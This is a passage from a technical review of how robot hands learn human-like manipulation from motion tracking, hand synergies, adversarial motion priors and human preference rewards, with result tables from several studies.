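where d and θ are the errors in position and orientation of the object (o) and the wrist (w). With distances in metres, an error of 1 centimetre in the object's position leaves 4.5 of the 10 points for that term, and 3 centimetres leaves 0.9. Further terms reward the hand for matching the person's finger positions, speeds and contacts, and penalise wasted power and abrupt commands. The attempt ends as soon as the object, wrist or a finger strays too far from the clip.

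In a generalisation environment, the hand and object start far from their recorded positions, and the program randomly shifts and rotates the goals. The policy receives a reward of 20 for each goal it reaches and 50 for the last one, plus up to 3 per step for keeping the wrist near its goal, but no reward for finger posture.

Training maximises a weighted sum of the two returns:

J = p·J_track + (1 − p)·J_gen

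In the first stage p is 1, so the policy only tracks, and in the second p is 0.5. The same network controls the hand throughout, and its inputs don't indicate which kind of environment it is in. A strange grip learned in a generalisation environment would therefore tend to reappear in the tracking environments, where it lowers the reward. Tracking thus determines which grip the policy uses when the goal-reaching reward allows several, and unlike DAPG's imitation term, it doesn't fade during training.

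Kuang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 12 objects, with one training clip and two unseen clips for each:

| Training | Progress through the training clip | Progress through unseen clips | Share of ten random goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 97% | 32% | 15% |
| Goal-reaching only | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Both | 97% | 80% | 52% |

A policy trained only to track a clip can do little more than replay it. Every starting position, goal and reward comes from that clip, and each attempt ends if the hand departs from the clip's motion, so the policy gets no training in recovering from other positions.

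The result for goal-reaching alone is less informative about grasps, because the policy that Kuang and colleagues trained this way mostly failed to move the object. On the training clips, the policy followed the wrist goals, keeping its wrist an average of 3.7 centimetres from the person's, but the object was 34 centimetres from where it should have been. So this test shows that the clip helps the policy find a way to handle the object, but the argument that goal-reaching leads to unnatural grasps still rests on the pictures of SimToolReal.

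On the unseen clips, AdaDex's wrist was on average 14 centimetres and 73 degrees from the person's, about the same as for the version that had never tracked anyone. These averages include the time after a failure, which inflates them, and they don't measure how closely the fingers matched the person's. The training reward already compares every finger with the person's, so the researchers could have reported that distance, but they published only wrist and object errors and pictures of the grasps.

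Kuang and colleagues demonstrated several movements from motion capture and video on a real arm and hand, including grasping a thin hammer, pouring from a cup and turning a cube in the hand. *DexCast* (2026) criticises earlier methods that reproduce skills from video for staying in simulation or merely replaying simulated movements on the robot. Some of Kuang and colleagues' runs were replays, but in others the policy reacted to camera images of the object 30 times a second. They give no success rates for either kind of run. Each policy covers only one object and one clip, and training it takes two stages of a day or two each on a single graphics card.

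### When the robot's hand can't do what the person's did

Even a perfect recording would not fit every robot. The Adroit hand failed with the mustard bottle even after 50 demonstrations because, according to Qin and colleagues, its thumb and fingers can't close tightly enough around the bottle. The Schunk hand, whose thumb moves more freely, succeeded 75 percent of the time with the same recordings. In the journal version of the paper, Qin and colleagues add that retargeted demonstrations work less well for opening a door with a two-jawed gripper, which can't wrap around a handle.

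Differences in size between the robot and a person also cause problems. The LEAP hand is too large to hold ordinary scissors as a person does, so Feng and colleagues printed a pair twice the normal size. In the DexMan experiments, the humanoid began to lift a guitar correctly but ended up in an awkward position because its arms were shorter than the demonstrator's.

Hong and Zhang deal with the mismatch by fitting the MANO model to the robot, as if the robot were a person with unusual finger lengths, so that the predictor can start from the robot's actual posture. They then retarget the prediction back to the robot, and ran the resulting policies on three commercial hands. For the AdaDex comparisons, Kuang and colleagues largely avoided the mismatch by simulating a 22-joint hand modelled on MANO. Their figures therefore measure what a policy can learn from a clip when the hand fits it well,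 and may be too optimistic for a robot with four thick fingers.

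## Can a general prior over hand movement replace demonstrations of the task?

Retargeting lets a robot learn from ordinary recordings, but someone still has to record the task. Each AdaDex policy of Kuang and colleagues, for instance, starts from a clip of a person handling the same object. A motion prior is a model of how human hands usually move. Ideally, a designer would build it once, from movements that may be unrelated to the task, and reuse it across tasks. The designer can use it to shape the random movements a robot hand tries during training, limit the hand's actions, or reward the hand for moving like a person. The reward can be based on recorded movement or people's ratings.

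### How few patterns describe a hand

A general prior is plausible because human finger joints rarely move independently. Santello and colleagues (1998), in *Postural Hand Synergies for Tool Use*, asked people to shape their right hand as if to grasp and use many familiar objects, and measured 15 joint angles. They then applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It describes a posture q as

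q ≈ q̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where q̄ is the average posture, each v is a fixed pattern of joint changes, and each c is how far the hand has moved along that pattern. Researchers call such a pattern a synergy. The strongest one usually bends the base and middle joints of all the fingers together, which closes the hand. Two patterns accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in posture.

Santello and colleagues found that the weaker patterns were not random and carried further information about the object. The people in this experiment had no object in their hands. Later studies with real objects found more patterns, according to the review *Neural bases of hand synergies*.

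Using a tool takes more patterns still. West and Hogan (2025), in *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach-and-grasp and functional object manipulation*, had seven people pick up tools and then use them to install wiring. They calculated how much of the movement during use the patterns from grasping the same tool could explain:

| Tool | Explained by patterns from grasping | Explained by patterns from use |
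|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 75% | 92% |
| Zip tie | 55% | 92% |
| Screwdriver | 44% | 92% |

Scissors keep the fingers in place, whereas a screwdriver has to be regripped repeatedly. West and Hogan kept fewer patterns for grasping (3.5 on average) than for tool use (5.6), which explains part of the gap. Even so, a robot hand that could move only along grasping patterns would probably struggle to drive a screw.

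### Human patterns in the exploration noise

Several earlier systems let the policy command synergies instead of separate joints. Gupta and colleagues asked whether this helps because of the commands themselves or because the hand then tries more useful movements. For their method, EigenDEXplore, they took hand poses from a 100,000-hour collection of first-person video, retargeted them to each robot hand and extracted the main patterns. Nine patterns cover 90 percent of the variation for the 22-joint Sharpa hand.

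The policy still commands every joint. Only the noise around its preferred command μ(s) changes:

q* = μ(s) + σ_q·η_q + Eᵀ(σ_e·η_e)

Here q* is the list of joint targets that the hand tries, η_q and η_e are independent random numbers, the σ terms set their size, and the rows of E are the human patterns. The covariance of the noise, which describes how much each joint varies and which joints vary together, is

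Σ = diag(σ_q²) + Eᵀ diag(σ_e²) E

The first part has no links between joints. The second adds them. At the start of training, each part supplies half the total variance.

As a simplified case, suppose a grasp requires ten joints to bend at once, and the only human movement pattern bends all ten equally. With independent noise, all ten joints move in the bending direction about once in 1,000 tries (1/2¹⁰). If half of each joint's noise variance comes from the shared pattern, this happens once in 11 tries. Real hands have several patterns, and the variance is split among them, so the gain is smaller.

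Gupta and colleagues compared four arrangements on SimToolReal's tool handling and DeXtreme's cube turning, using five training runs each. The figures are the average number of goals reached in a row in simulation:

| Method | What the policy commands | What the noise varies | SimToolReal | DeXtreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-Space | Every joint | Each joint separately | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Eigen-Space | Human patterns only | Human patterns | Above Joint-Space, but the lead faded with harder goals | Poor |
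| Eigen-Residual | Both | Both | Slightly below EigenDEXplore | Slightly below EigenDEXplore |
| EigenDEXplore | Every joint | Both | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Eigen-Space did poorly on the cube because it confined the hand's 16 joints to ten patterns, and turning a large cube needs finger positions that people rarely use. EigenDEXplore makes human-like movements more likely without ruling out other movements.

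It also matters that the patterns come from human movement. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a planner that refines movements by trial in simulation. When they replaced the human patterns with random ones of the same strength, the planner did worse than with independent noise.

The prior helped much less where the reward already guided the hand. In DexMachina's two-handed tasks, training normally includes rewards for human-like motion and contact, and a virtual controller that at first helps to move the object. With these aids, EigenDEXplore and independent noise performed about equally in most settings. When training used only the reward for moving the object correctly, EigenDEXplore raised the tracking score for an Allegro Hand holding a box from 0.46 to 0.80. The prior and the extra guidance therefore seem to solve much the same problem of finding a useful contact.

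All these figures measure success, not how human-like the movement was. The evidence for that comes from the real tool-use trials, where the EigenDEXplore policy held the tool with the pads of the thumb, index and middle fingers and supported it with the side of the ring finger, instead of using the slippery hold against the backs of the fingers described earlier. It completed 82 percent of the demonstrated path on average, compared with 33 percent for the policy trained with independent noise.

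Both policies were trained with the same reward. In simulation, the policy with the conventional grip reached 14.1 goals in a row and the one with the odd grip reached 4.9, so the odd grip probably earned less reward. If so, the reward was higher for the better grip, but training with independent noise failed to find it. An odd movement can therefore come from a poor search even when a normal one would earn more reward. Each method had only one long training run, so luck may account for some of the difference.

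Gupta and colleagues discard the human patterns after training, and the patterns never affect the reward. If an odd movement earned more reward than a natural one, this kind of prior would not penalize it.

### A compact action space on a real hand

The method in *LAMP* does confine the hand's actions, yet it gave the smooth motion and high success on real hardware described earlier. One network takes the last eight hand commands and predicts a point z in a two-dimensional space. A decoder D turns any point in that space into targets for the hand's six joints. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning then only shift the point:

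command = D(z + Δz_imitation + Δz_reinforcement)

Because the starting point depends on recent commands, the hand tends to continue the movement it has begun. Without the recent commands, average success after reinforcement learning fell from 99 to 74 percent. With the commands but a larger space, it was 55 percent.

They also measured how far a small exploratory change takes the hand from the nearest demonstrated posture. Changing the joints independently moved the hand almost directly away from the demonstrations. Changes along two principal components still left it far from them, and LAMP's changes stayed closest on most tasks. The decoder can follow a curve through the data, whereas principal components are limited to a flat plane.

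A restriction that hurt the cube-turning hand helped here because the two-dimensional space contained the movements the hand needed. It contained them because the LAMP hand has only six joints and the researchers trained a separate prior for each task on 20 to 50 demonstrations of that task. MAQ likewise takes its movement segments from recordings of the task. These methods make good use of demonstrations but don't replace them, and *LAMP* leaves a prior shared between tasks to future work.

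### A reward for resembling recorded movement

A prior can also enter the reward. In *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced adversarial motion priors for animated characters, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell recorded movements from the policy's. It sees only a short piece of movement, such as two successive states, and produces a number D. A common version trains it to minimise

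E_recorded[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²]

so that D approaches 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the policy's. The policy then receives a style reward, which *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives, up to a scaling factor, as

r_style = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

If p is how often a movement occurs in the recordings and π is how often the policy makes it, the ideal discriminator gives D = (p − π)/(p + π). The style reward then depends on how the two frequencies compare:

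| How often the policy makes the movement | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Often, though the recordings never contain it | −1 | 0 |
| Three times as often as in the recordings | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0.75 |
| A third as often | 0.5 | 0.94 |

The reward is highest for human movements that the policy produces too rarely, so it pushes the policy towards the whole range of recorded movement. Unlike motion tracking, which requires a specified posture for each moment of the task, this reward can use recordings that don't show the task at all.

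The discriminator learns what natural posture looks like, so the designer doesn't have to write a posture term by hand. The designer still has to choose how to weight the style reward against the task reward. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies this method to tool use, sets the weighting manually before training.

In *Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization*, Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the method on two simulated Shadow hands. They report that policies trained on task reward alone bend joints back to extremes to avoid touching wrong keys. If so, the task reward is misspecified, because it penalises wrong notes and so favours overextending fingers to keep them from playing any.

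Their entire human dataset is 18.7 seconds of casual playing, recorded with a virtual-reality headset. It matches none of the songs in the test, and they reused it for all four. They compared their method with PianoMime, an earlier method that makes the fingertips follow a pianist's:

| Average over four songs | PianoMime | With the style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the keys pressed (1 is perfect) | 0.956 | 0.944 |
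| Strain: squared distance of joints from mid-range | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Error in how the two outer finger joints bend together | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Unevenness of the finger's curve | 1.77 | 1.18 |

Posture improved considerably on these measures, with little loss of accuracy. But the measures come from assumptions about anatomy, such as the rule that the last joint of a finger bends two-thirds as far as the middle one. Qiu and colleagues published no scores for the human recording and no ratings by viewers, so it is unclear how close the hands' posture came to a person's.

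The prior also didn't replace demonstrations of the songs, because a controller first moves the fingertips along precomputed paths taken from a demonstrator, and the policy adds small corrections. The 18.7 seconds of data removed the need to record the pianist's full hand posture for each song, which is much harder to collect than fingertip positions. Qiu and colleagues note that in very fast passages, timing demands can override the style reward and briefly worsen the posture.

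### A prior for thousands of objects

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors*, tested a prior on a much wider range of objects. Their method, AffordDex, first trains a policy for a simulated Shadow hand to track about 2,200 recordings of people's right hands handling objects. It then freezes this policy and trains a second one that adds corrections to the first one's actions.

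The second stage rewards reaching the object and moving it to a goal, and subtracts 10 for each fingertip within 3 centimetres of a part the hand should not touch, such as the blade of a knife. An AI model names that part from six pictures of the object, and other programs locate it on the surface.

Zhao and colleagues added the human policy and the contact penalty one at a time:

| Training | Success | Human-likeness rating | Contact score (lower is better) |
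|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.4% | 5.2 | 27 |
| Human policy | 87.9% | 8.2 | 22 |
| Human policy and contact penalty | 89.2% | 8.6 | 4 |

The human policy accounts for most of the gain in human-likeness but does little to keep the fingers off the forbidden part. The paper defines the contact score as a count of fingertips that stay away from that part, but in its tables a lower score is better. The tables are probably right, since the penalty lowered the score and a stronger penalty brought it to zero.

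Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, scored the human-likeness of the grasps from videos, based on the path, smoothness and coordination of the hand. Zhao and colleagues do not report checking these scores against people's ratings, so the large gap between 5.2 and 8.2 shows only that the AI model gave higher scores for human-likeness.

AffordDex succeeded 85 percent of the time on object categories absent from training, with a rating of 8.1. The strongest earlier method, UniDexGrasp++, succeeded 83 percent of the time, with a rating of 5.0. Nobody had demonstrated how to grasp those objects for the robot. This is good evidence that a general prior can replace task demonstrations when the task is to pick something up and move it, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the task is to use a tool.

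Zhao and colleagues also list a success rate of about 21 percent for DAPG on familiar objects. That version of DAPG used demonstrations from a motion planner rather than from people, so the figure doesn't show that the prior beats human demonstrations.

### A reward learned from people's choices

People can recognise an odd movement without being able to define it, so their judgments could supply the missing reward directly. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues applied a method that language-model developers also use. Five people watched pairs of videos of two simulated Shadow hands doing the same task and chose the more human-like one, or "not sure". Each choice took 10 to 20 seconds, and the researchers collected 1,000 per round.

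A network called the reward model then learned a score r for short stretches of movement, such that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Each stretch lasts eight steps, or about a third of a second, and contains only the joint angles and finger commands of one hand. When one whole video is preferred over another, every stretch in it is labeled as better, including any awkward ones. The researchers presumably relied on the large number of examples, at least 100,000 per round, to average out such errors.

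To retrain the policies, they added the score to the task reward:

r = r_task + α·c·r_model

Here c follows the average size of the task reward, so that neither part swamps the other, and α sets the balance. They repeated the cycle of ratings and training four times. The same five people then compared the retrained policies with the originals:

| Comparison | Retrained preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | Success, original → retrained |
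|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, 17 training tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | Not reported |
| After four rounds, 17 training tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| After four rounds, four new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 0.48 → 0.47 |

On the training tasks, the evaluators chose the retrained policy in 73 percent of the comparisons where they had a preference. They saw no clear difference in half the comparisons, so the typical improvement was modest. The same five evaluators had supplied the ratings for training, so the result shows that the policies moved towards their taste, which outside viewers might not share. The smaller gain on new tasks suggests that the reward model learned something general about hand movement, though those tasks resembled the training ones.

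About half of the drop in success came from a single one-handed task, where the rate fell from 0.98 to 0.40. More human-like movement doesn't always lower success, though. Success at uncapping a pen rose from 0.66 to 0.78, and the evaluators preferred the new policy in 74 percent of comparisons and the original in none.

Could simple penalties have done the same job? Ding and colleagues compared the reward model with penalties on torque and energy use on four tasks:

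| Task | Original | Reward model | Torque and energy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch an object | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Hand an object over | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Uncap a pen | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

With the penalties, the hand kept its fingers almost straight on the bottle-cap task and never removed the cap. On the other tasks, the hands made fewer unnecessary movements, but some fingers still twisted or stuck out. A straight finger that barely moves uses little energy, so these penalties can favour a stiff posture over a human one. The group reports only one setting of the penalty weights, and smaller weights might have lowered the success rate less.

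A policy can also score higher on the reward model while largely ceasing to do the task, as happened when Ding and colleagues replaced the task reward with a penalty for departing from the policy's original behaviour. They also found that ratings can't help if none of the videos shows a human-like attempt, because people can only choose between movements the policies already make. This happened with a task of swinging a cup.

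### A natural grip on the wrong part of a tool

Suppose a hand closes round a hammer twice in exactly the same posture, once on the handle and once on the neck just below the head. The joint angles and speeds are identical, so a prior that depends only on them can't distinguish the two grips:

| Prior | What it acts on | Can it prevent an odd movement that the task reward favours? | Does it register where the hand touches the object? |
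|---|---|---|---|
| EigenDEXplore | Random changes to joint targets | No | No |
| LAMP | Hand commands | Yes, if the decoder can't produce it | Only indirectly, through demonstrations of the task |
| Piano style reward | Joint angles, joint speeds, fingertip heights | Yes, with enough weight | No |
| AffordDex, human policy alone | The starting action, before correction | Partly, since the correction can override it | Hardly, judging by its contact scores |
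| Ding and colleagues' reward model | Joint angles and finger commands | Yes, with enough weight | No |

A discriminator could take the object into account. *PhysHSI* (2025), a system for whole humanoid robots, includes the object's position in the discriminator's input, so that the discriminator can connect each movement with approaching, lifting, carrying or placing. A similar discriminator for hands could learn that people hold a hammer by its handle, but only from recordings of people holding hammers. Collecting those recordings would require much of the work that a general prior was meant to avoid.

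The contact penalty in AffordDex avoids those recordings by using an AI model's general knowledge of objects. Halving the penalty's chosen weight worsened the contact score from 4 to 16, while doubling it improved the score to 0 but lowered success from 89.2 to 87.1 percent. Six pictures of a complicated object can also miss part of it. The penalty only discourages contact with the wrong places, so a hand that avoids a knife's blade can still hold the handle the wrong way round for cutting.
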